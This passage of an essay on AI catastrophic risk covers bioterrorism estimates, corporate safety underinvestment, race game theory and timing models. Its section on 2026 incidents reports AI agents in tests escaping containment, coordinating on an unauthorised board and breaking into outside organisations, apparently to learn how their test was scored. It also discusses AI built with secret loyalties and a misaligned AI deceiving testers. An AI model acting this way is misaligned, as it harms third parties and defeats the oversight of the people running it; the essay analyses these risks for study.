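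Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to quantify the danger from individuals and very small groups. He started with the number of people who have the relevant education, then estimated how many of them could make a virus, would escape detection and would try it in a given year. He also estimated how likely an attack would be to start an epidemic and how many people would die. In his scenario, an AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. This raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent and adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

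Righetti's range for the higher figure is very wide, from 0.15 to 13 per cent, although a panel of experts and forecasters gave fairly similar medians. He assumes that fewer than one capable person in a million would try in any year. Most of our protection therefore comes from how few people want to do this. Better AI wouldn't change that, but it would let more of those few succeed.

In his model, an AI can also coach people who do the work themselves. A superintelligence could do most of the thinking, leaving its owners to provide materials, a building and a way to avoid the police. Aum Shinrikyo had money and buildings, and for years the police left its weapons programmes alone. Its failures are therefore good evidence of what such groups can do with current tools, but much weaker evidence of what they could do with a superintelligence. But the cult sprayed a city with a poison that hadn't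 harmed its own test mice, so a group like it would probably not check very carefully whether its AI was obeying it.

### A company that means no harm

A company can endanger everybody even if none of its employees is malicious, because other people would bear most of the harm. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and its system has some chance of doing $100 trillion of damage. A safety measure costing $5 billion would lower that chance by a tenth of a percentage point. On average, this would save the world $100 billion. But the shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so the measure would save them only $1 billion on average, which gives them a financial reason not to pay for it.

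The company would underinvest in safety even if it had no competitors, though competition would make this worse. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy doubt that even a scientific and ethical consensus would make companies put safety first.

Executives would die too in the worst catastrophes, which probably makes them somewhat more careful. But an executive who accepts a 1 per cent chance of death in return for extraordinary wealth and a place in history is also accepting it for eight billion other people, most of whom get neither. He may sincerely believe that the risk is much smaller than it is, especially if his career depends on that belief.

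Neglect of this kind can also help malicious actors. Zhang describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights in August 2025. On a test of practical biological knowledge, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the company's researchers concluded that the release could add new biological risk. OpenAI released it anyway. Other downloadable models did about as well on the test, so the release probably added little risk. But every developer can justify a release by pointing to earlier ones, and the models available to download keep getting more capable.

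### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

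The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

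Hugging Face defended itself partly with GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer. Delangue is probably right about companies like his own, which employ people who can use an open-weight model in an emergency, but few hospitals have such staff.

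On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that it had set up wrongly, going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training or testing. Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation.

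Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted these incidents, and both companies employ people who work full-time on preventing them. Whether the incidents count as neglect is debatable, since a company can spend generously on safety and still have an accident. But Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI recognised it, which suggests that OpenAI was not watching its agents closely enough. Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in that came from another company's test, which shows how underinvestment in safety harms outsiders. To OpenAI's credit, outside investigators published their findings within about six weeks, whereas at Sverdlovsk this took more than a decade.

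### When the company's leaders want power

The owners of a company might use a superintelligence to rule the world even if they didn't want to hurt anyone. Unlike a head of government who seizes power from inside, they would start without an army, and if an executive openly declared himself in charge, the government would probably send soldiers to stop him within hours.

The leaders of an AI company could seek power by selling to the state. If the armed forces, the police and the ministries all came to depend on the company's AI, its leaders could build in a secret loyalty to themselves and wait. They might never need to use it openly, because a government that couldn't pay its soldiers or run its power grid without the company would find it very hard to refuse the company anything. This is harder to guard against than misuse by an outsider, because the people giving the improper orders also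 designed the safeguards.

There is no evidence so far that anyone has attempted this, and it would require a system far more reliable than one whose agents leave their assigned task to attack Hugging Face. The danger therefore grows as misalignment becomes less of a problem. A government could protect itself by buying from several suppliers, as long as several companies can still compete.

### Comparing the evidence

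The evidence for neglect is more direct. While being tested, leading companies' own AI systems broke into several unrelated organisations within a few months, and at least one company didn't notice until after the victim had gone public. The harm was small, but it came from the kind of project most likely to build the first superintelligence, and more capable agents could do much more damage in an equally poorly contained test.

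The evidence on malice consists of a cult's failed attempt at biological weapons thirty years ago, estimates that differ by a factor of 100, and tests of what malicious users could do with downloadable models. No malicious private group is known to have built or stolen a leading AI. That is only mildly reassuring, because such groups get capable systems late. We would expect to see little from them until a sufficiently dangerous model could be downloaded, and by then nobody could withdraw it. Still, neglect by private projects probably deserves more attention today than malice.

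Slowing down careful developers directly addresses the risk from neglect. If the danger is that OpenAI doesn't know what its agents are doing, a slowdown makes everyone safer, provided that OpenAI uses the extra time to find out.

A delay doesn't make a malicious group less malicious. If every closed developer stopped for a year, the group's supply of better models would probably slow too, though by less than the careful developers' own progress, because the makers of open-weight models learn a good deal from the leaders. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weakness at hacking may have to do with distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, and a developer that relies on distillation needs somebody ahead of it to copy. In the less likely case that the makers of open-weight models kept up their pace during the pause, they would close their lag of four to eight months,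 and the best AI in the world might be free to download.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get something as good. When only the careful developers slow down, defenders have more time before the next dangerous ability exists, but a smaller lead over attackers once it does.

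## The choice between slowing down and staying ahead

Whether a careful project should delay its launch to make its system safer depends on how much the extra work achieves, how close the nearest rival is, and how dangerous the rival's system would be.

### The break-even calculation

Suppose the project delays by *d* months. Let *a* be the chance that its own system causes a catastrophe if it launches after that delay, *q* the chance that a rival launches first, and *b* the chance that the rival's system causes a catastrophe, through misalignment or misuse. Both *a* and *q* change with the delay. The total risk is

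R(d) = (1 − q)a + qb

Write a′ and q′ for the rates at which *a* and *q* change per month. Normally a′ is negative, because the system gets safer, and q′ is positive. Differentiating gives R′ = (1 − q)a′ + q′(b − a), so a little more delay lowers the total risk when

(1 − q)(−a′) > q′(b − a)

The left side is the safety gained, multiplied by the chance that the project is still first and can use it. The right side is the extra chance of losing, multiplied by how much more dangerous the rival's system would be.

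If the rival's system would be just as safe, the right side is zero and the project can take as long as it likes. But every improvement to the project's own system widens the gap between *b* and *a*, so a project whose system is already fairly safe has more to lose by waiting.

Here is an invented example, worked out for a dangerous rival (b = 0.8) and a less dangerous one (b = 0.4).

| Months of delay | Own risk (a) | Chance a rival is first (q) | Total risk if b = 0.8 | Total risk if b = 0.4 |
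|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

In both cases, a six-month delay is better than launching at once or waiting a year. The first six months halve the project's own risk and raise the rival's chance of winning by 15 percentage points. The next six months reduce the project's own risk by only 5 more points and raise the rival's chance by another 25. With the dangerous rival, the first month of delay removes about 2.3 points of risk and adds about 1.3, while the seventh month removes about 0.6 points and adds 2.7.

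With these numbers, the six-month delay is better than no delay even if the rival's system is certain to cause a catastrophe, though only slightly (0.36 against 0.37). Delaying another six months is worthwhile only if *b* is below 0.25.

The best length of delay depends on these figures. If the rival is so close that *q* rises to 0.50 after six months and 0.80 after twelve, then with *b* = 0.8 the total risk rises from 0.35 with no delay to 0.48 and then 0.66, so the project should launch at once. It should also launch at once if safety work is slow, so that *a* falls only from 0.30 to 0.27 and then 0.25. With the original figures but a fairly safe rival (*b* = 0.2), a year's delay is best. The case for a moderate delay therefore depends on early safety work achieving a lot and the rival not being right behind.

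Nobody can measure these quantities well, and a project's leaders are likely to underestimate the danger of their own system and overestimate the danger of their rival's. Both mistakes make an early launch look better than it is, and the rival's leaders are probably making them too.

### What the formula leaves out

If the project does not know who its rival is, *b* has to be an average over everyone who might arrive first. Malicious groups mostly have to wait for models they can download, so a project that delays for only a few months is more likely to lose to another large developer than to a terrorist group. Its value of *b* should reflect this, and it would be a mistake to justify a launch by pointing to the worst imaginable rival.

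The careful project's safety findings may also spread. If it publishes them during a year's delay and they reduce the dangerous rival's risk from 0.8 to 0.6, the total risk after a year falls from 0.45 to 0.35, which equals the risk of launching at once. However, Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk. Selfish developers who value their own survival would accept more risk than is good for humanity, so a safer method, which lowers *b*, might also raise *q* by persuading them to launch when they would otherwise have held back.

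The formula also treats all outcomes short of catastrophe as equally good. Suppose the project's leaders think that living under a rival's superintelligence would be half as bad as a catastrophe, even if nothing went wrong. A rival with b = 0.4 would then count as if b were 0.7, which favours speed. People who disagree about racing with China may agree about how dangerous AI is and differ only on how bad it would be to live under a rival's superintelligence.

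### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

In the formula, the only disadvantage of waiting is that a rival might win. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers another. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured disease and ageing could save many of them. He compares launching one to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His calculation covers only the interests of people alive today.

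He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligent medicine gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch kills everybody with probability x, remaining life expectancy is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if x is below about 97 per cent.

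That number is of limited use because it is an average. A 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years is worth about 40 years on average, but hardly anyone would give up a normal life for it. Bostrom allows for this in later versions by valuing each additional year less than the one before, which lengthens the best delay somewhat.

He then asks how long to wait if safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The average person has roughly a 1 in 40 chance of dying during each year of delay, so waiting is worthwhile only while a year of safety work removes more risk than that. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a fifth each year, the best choice under his formula is to wait about 3.2 years and launch with a risk of about 10 per cent. If it falls by only a twentieth each year, the best choice is to launch immediately at the full 20 per cent risk, because the deaths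 during a delay would outweigh the small reduction in risk.

I doubt that many people would accept that advice if they cared at all about what happens after their own lifetimes. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, whereas a delay of a few years would barely affect them. Bostrom doesn't claim otherwise. In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk but left it for future work. In the comments on the LessWrong version, he wrote that he would not argue that the perspective he had used was the correct one. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

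Bostrom's more useful suggestion is to pause once AGI exists. Safety researchers could then test the actual system and get its help with their work, whereas before that they have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months after AGI arrives, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. A pause then would improve safety more per month than an earlier one. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly, sometimes more quickly than would happen by default, and then wait some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

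This plan depends on the guess about rapid progress being right. A misaligned system might deceive the people testing it, and its help with safety research would then do more harm than good. The plan also requires a developer that has hurried to AGI to stop just when the rewards are closest.

Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months. A project with a three-month lead can't wait 3.2 years and stay ahead unless its rivals wait too.

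### When the rival can respond

A rival may speed up if it sees a chance to overtake, or slow down because it no longer fears losing. So the chance *q* depends on both the length of the delay and what the rival expects the project to do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can describe this in two simple ways.

The pessimistic one is the *prisoner's dilemma*, which *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) traces to work at RAND in the 1950s. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each pair is country A's.

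| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If country B holds back, country A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A should therefore race whatever B does, and B should do the same. Both end up with 1, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Trust doesn't help, because a country that was certain its rival would hold back would still race to get the higher payoff.

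In a *trust dilemma*, also called a stag hunt, each country does best if both hold back. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while any of them can leave to catch a hare alone.

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A should do whatever B does. Both countries holding back is stable, and so is both racing, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability p, holding back gives A 10p on average, and racing gives 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when p is more than one in nine, so A can think B will probably cheat and still do better on average by holding back.

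Many people who want to race talk as though they were in a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post by a philosophy teacher, quotes Aschenbrenner's remark that hoping for an international treaty on safety seems "fanciful". In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty needs penalties strong enough to change the payoffs, but in a trust dilemma it may be enough for each side to see that the other is keeping its word.

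### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China would be a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions of people who want to race, namely that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. They argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous even for the winner.

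The first danger is war. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would have a reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the system was ready. Katzke and Futerman think the leader could avoid this risk in only three ways. The rival might not have noticed what superintelligence means, but then the leader would have nobody to race against. The leader might keep its project secret, but that would be hard because the project needs so much electricity and so many chips. Or the rival might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be very close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Good security would keep the rival from stealing the leader's work and erasing its lead, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack.

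The winner of the race might also lose control of its own system. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. To gain such an advantage before other countries caught up, the AI would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to adapt the methods for controlling it. Finally, the few people in charge of the system could use it to seize power at home, even if the winner was a democracy.

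If these dangers are large enough, winning alone is worth much less than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with the numbers in the trust dilemma above, except that their printed table gives the payoff of 2 to the country that holds back alone. Holding back would then always be the better choice, so the payoffs for holding back alone and racing alone must be swapped to fit their argument.

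One of their examples connects the game to the break-even calculation. An American government believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building it if America refrains. It considers Chinese military dominance as bad as losing control. Since 10 is less than 20, it will build the system. But the 20 per cent partly reflects what China expects America to do. If inspections lowered it to 5 per cent, the government would have a good reason to stop.

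### Whether the assumptions hold

Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely a loss of control is. But the type of game depends on that likelihood, because a country that expects to control its system may think winning alone is worth far more than 2. If winning alone were worth 9, a country would have to be more than 50 per cent confident in its rival's restraint before holding back. If it were worth 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Their argument shows that the race could be a trust dilemma, and the dangers they describe make this plausible, but they don't establish how bad those dangers have to be for it to be one.

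Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate this for a simplified model. Racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the racing country wins, a figure they base loosely on surveys of experts. A safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs C. If the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0. When two countries are level and each has a good idea of what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give three results:

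- if C is below about 1.6, both countries race;
- if C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma;
- if C is above about 8.9, both hold back whatever the other does.

A government that thought extinction was twice as bad as victory was good would therefore be in a trust dilemma. If the countries are less sure what it takes to build superintelligence, cutting corners is less certain to bring victory. Doubling this uncertainty in the model lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

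The results are less comforting for a careful leader when the countries are unequal. Suppose one country is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time if both make the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader holds back because it is likely to win anyway, while the other country races because cutting corners is its best chance. Both choices are sensible, and the leader cannot stop the other country from racing by setting a good example.

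I wouldn't put much weight on the exact thresholds. In this model, holding back removes all risk, which no amount of safety work can guarantee. The race also ends with the first superintelligence, although the loser might still build a dangerous one later. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe. Still, the general result is believable, and other modellers have found something similar. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

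The best reply to Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* is that governments act on what they believe. A president who believes that superintelligence will win wars and that his engineers will keep it under control will find racing alone very attractive, and he will behave as though he were in a prisoner's dilemma even if he is wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives some reason to think that this describes the American government, which has announced that it intends to pursue global AI dominance while showing little concern about misalignment. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments understand the strategic situation. That assumption is fair when criticising someone else's argument for racing, but it makes their conclusion that cooperation is achievable much less secure.

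According to *Toby Ord on Where AGI Timelines Go Wrong*, a summary of his views, Ord expects an agreement between America and China to become more plausible as existing systems make the danger visible. But he also thinks that if progress suddenly accelerates, the first developer to benefit could pull years ahead, which would increase the pressure to race. Governments might therefore be persuaded to negotiate when they have the least time to do so.

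War is also less likely than Katzke and Futerman suggest, at least for now. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction won't go to war over it, and that neither America nor China would lightly attack a nuclear power for doing something apparently harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. Some experts doubt that even a superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure protecting a nuclear arsenal. If they are right, rivals have less reason to fear superintelligence, but there is also less to gain from racing to build it.

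Finally, there may not be much of a race between governments yet. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and much of the American lobbying based on the opposite claim comes from technology companies. However, Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has pointed to a plan announced by the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The plan shows that a large Chinese company has this ambition, but it is weak evidence about the government. Still, in a trust dilemma, a false belief that the other side is racing is enough to start a race, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if enough Americans insist that it already is.

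## How competition lowers caution

A project that fears losing usually skips some precautions, such as a few weeks of testing, rather than dropping them all at once. How much it skips depends on how close its rival is and how much it minds losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this, which later researchers have extended and disputed.

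### How much caution a leader can afford

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity*, meaning how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, one with an enmity of 0.5 thinks a rival's safe AI would be half as bad as a disaster, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks it would be just as bad. The model leaves out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

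Now suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is more capable by an amount Δ. The leader chooses safety level s. If the follower lets the leader win, it expects to get s(1 − e). If it wants to overtake, it has to make up for its lower capability by taking fewer precautions, so its safety level must be slightly below s − Δ, and that is also what it can expect to get. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

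s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't give the follower a reason to overtake it. This level is s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e. The follower stays just behind, with a safety level of (1 − e)Δ/e.

Going from no precautions to complete safety lowers a team's score by one point. A capability advantage of 0.2 therefore offsets only a fifth of full precautions, and the leader can take more than that and still win only if the follower doesn't much mind losing.

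| Follower's enmity (Δ = 0.2) | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

With an enmity of 0.5 and a leader at a safety level of 0.4, the follower gets 0.2 by losing and just under 0.2 by overtaking, so it doesn't overtake. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.5, the follower would get 0.25 by losing and almost 0.3 by overtaking. It would then overtake, and the resulting AI would have a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

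Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity enters the calculation. A careful project that would be happy for its rival to succeed still has to take fewer precautions if the rival would hate to lose. A malicious follower is close to the worst case because it wants the power for itself, so its enmity is probably near 1. In this model, a malicious project can therefore cause a disaster without building anything, by frightening a careful one into launching too early.

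These results depend on the assumption that every precaution slows a project down. Miles Brundage doubted this when he suggested that customers might reward safety. If he is right, some precautions don't slow a project down at all. Like the model of Roussel and colleagues, the model behind these results assumes that the race ends when the first AI is built.

### More rivals and better information

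To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues give each team a random capability between 0 and some maximum µ. If µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, because skimping on safety can raise a team's score by at most 1. If µ is close to zero, almost any team can win by being reckless enough, and no team takes any precautions.

They then compare three situations. In one, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so the gain is εse/µ. The loss is ε/n, from the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, doubling the number of teams halves each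 team's safety level, since a team that will probably lose has little reason to worry about the safety of its own system.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so more capable teams are more careful. If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team chooses s = Δ/e as before, where Δ is its advantage over the runner-up. For µ = 2, the formulas give the following risks of disaster.

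| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column. When capabilities are public, this happens because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams competing alone. The average gap between the top two is µ/(n + 1), which for µ = 2 is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

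As an exception, extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to about 1.3 per cent.

The more surprising result is that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Teams that discover they are nearly level skip precautions they would have taken if they hadn't known. Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, but it is hardly possible any more. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Today, anyone can look up how the leading models compare on public tests, so the industry has roughly moved from the left of the table towards the right.

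Public information is safer than private information when skill matters little and enmity is low. With two teams and µ and e both at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent if both teams' capabilities are public and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own.

These results concern what teams know about each other's capability, so they are not a general argument for secrecy. An inspector who could confirm that a rival was taking proper precautions would provide a different kind of information. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that teams need to reach an agreement.

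### When a small advantage doesn't settle the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. In reality, a slightly weaker team may get lucky or bet on a better method, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) include chance in their model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. The model's *decisiveness* parameter sets how reliably the team with the higher score wins. At a decisiveness of 6, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65 per cent of the time. At 20 it wins about 88 per cent of the time, and at infinity it always wins, as in the older model.

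Races are usually safer when small advantages are less likely to decide them, because cutting corners then improves a team's chances less. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may cut corners if they find that they are close, or feel less pressure to do so if they find that they are far apart. The first effect is stronger when small advantages decide the race, which makes public knowledge of capabilities more dangerous than private knowledge, but the second is stronger in less decisive races.

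In an example from an earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), with two teams, µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if decisiveness is above about 6. Even then, the difference may not matter much. In the extreme case where the higher score always wins, the risk is about 49 per cent either way under the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice*. The claim that complete ignorance is safest is better supported, since in the draft it is never more dangerous than the alternatives.

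A developer that thinks the race to AGI is decisive will cut more corners, and developers may disagree about whether it is. The draft suggests that if they mainly need more computing power for methods they already know, the one with the most will probably win, and the race is decisive. If they still need to discover new algorithms, a smaller team could find them first.

Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI is dangerous. If the loser's system can cause a disaster too, both teams take less care. One reason is that losers tend to be the weaker teams, which cut more corners. The other is that, as with pollution, each side bears the full burden of its own restraint but shares the benefit with everyone. If enmity is 1 and no team knows any team's capability, even its own, teams that were already cutting corners choose half as much safety when both teams' precautions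 matter equally as when only the winner's matter.

A large advantage may not be safe either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery and colleagues report that in an earlier version of that work, a wider gap lowers the risk of disaster when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. This contradicts *Racing to the Precipice*, where a wider gap always helps because a follower that is far enough behind gives up. A state that regards defeat as the end of its existence might instead deploy whatever it has, even if it is far behind.

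According to the draft, the Manhattan Project favoured speed partly because the American government didn't know how far Germany had got with its own atomic bomb. The draft also cites Daniel Ellsberg, who noted that the project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. In the models, teams become more careful as soon as the threat from their rival fades, but deadlines, habits and careers may keep a real project hurrying.

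### When recklessness spreads

A developer that sees a careless rival pull ahead may abandon its own precautions. Han, Pereira and colleagues studied this in *To regulate or not* (2019), using simulated developers that race in pairs over many rounds and tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. In each round, a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE play costs money and moves the developer forward at normal speed. UNSAFE play costs nothing extra and is faster, for example by a factor of 1.5, but it risks a setback that wipes out the developer's winnings. Some developers always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and others start with SAFE and then copy their rival's last move.

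If the final prize is much larger than anything the developers earn along the way, their earnings depend almost entirely on the prize. Two SAFE developers finish together and share it. An UNSAFE developer always beats a SAFE one and finishes in two-thirds of the normal time, which makes the prize worth 1.5 times as much because the model measures earnings per round. The figures below show one developer's expected earnings if constant UNSAFE play carries a 60 per cent risk of a setback. One unit is the whole prize spread over a race at normal speed.

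| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Plays SAFE | 0.5 | 0 |
| Plays UNSAFE | 0.6 | 0.3 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma, since a developer earns more by playing UNSAFE whatever its rival does. At a 70 per cent risk, however, playing UNSAFE against a SAFE rival earns only 0.45, so two SAFE developers have no reason to change. The game is then a trust dilemma, in which a developer that plays SAFE does badly if its rival plays UNSAFE.

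If UNSAFE developers are *s* times as fast as SAFE ones, two SAFE developers do better than two UNSAFE ones when the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/s. SAFE play spreads only if it also earns more than UNSAFE play against an even mixture of SAFE and UNSAFE rivals, which requires a risk above 1 − 1/(3s). When UNSAFE play is 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33 and 78 per cent. At risks between them, everyone would be better off playing SAFE, but UNSAFE play takes over. Developers that copy their rivals don't prevent this, because an UNSAFE rival is already ahead by the time they respond.

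As the number of developers rises above two, UNSAFE play wrongly takes over across a wider range of risk levels, until even very high risks don't protect the SAFE players. One UNSAFE developer is enough to beat a group of SAFE ones, and a larger group is more likely to include an UNSAFE developer.

When the prize is far away, developers depend on what they earn each round, and SAFE play does much better. Han and colleagues conclude that if the prize is distant and the risk is low, society might even gain by encouraging more risk. This conclusion depends on a model in which UNSAFE developers lose their winnings in a setback and "social welfare" is the developers' average earnings. They report broadly similar results when other developers share the damage, but nobody outside the race has anything to lose. The model is reasonable for a company that might launch a product and be sued, but we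 can't use it to decide how much risk to accept if a setback could kill people who never entered the race.

### Racing towards a loss

One might expect developers to stop once the possible catastrophe is bad enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they won't if everyone suffers the catastrophe equally. Two rivals have an AGI that is safe with probability π. Deploying it costs *I*, the winner gets a prize worth *V*, and a catastrophe would cost each of them *D*. If the loser gets nothing, their expected payoffs are

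First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a rival compares being first with being second. Being first is better than being second whenever πV is more than I, but it is better than having no AGI at all only if πV is more than (1 − π)D + I. Tan calls the range between these two conditions the "suicide region", where rivals race even though they expect to end up worse off than with no AGI.

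Here is an invented example in which the AGI is 80 per cent safe and costs $1 trillion to deploy.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each side | Prize above which they race | Prize above which deploying pays for the winner | Prize above which it pays for both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $3.75 trillion | $6.25 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $26.25 trillion | $51.25 trillion |
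| $1,000 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $251.25 trillion | $501.25 trillion |

A worse catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which racing is a mistake, but it doesn't make anyone race less. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more terrible war makes a first strike less attractive. In the race to AGI, holding back doesn't protect a country from its rival's accident.

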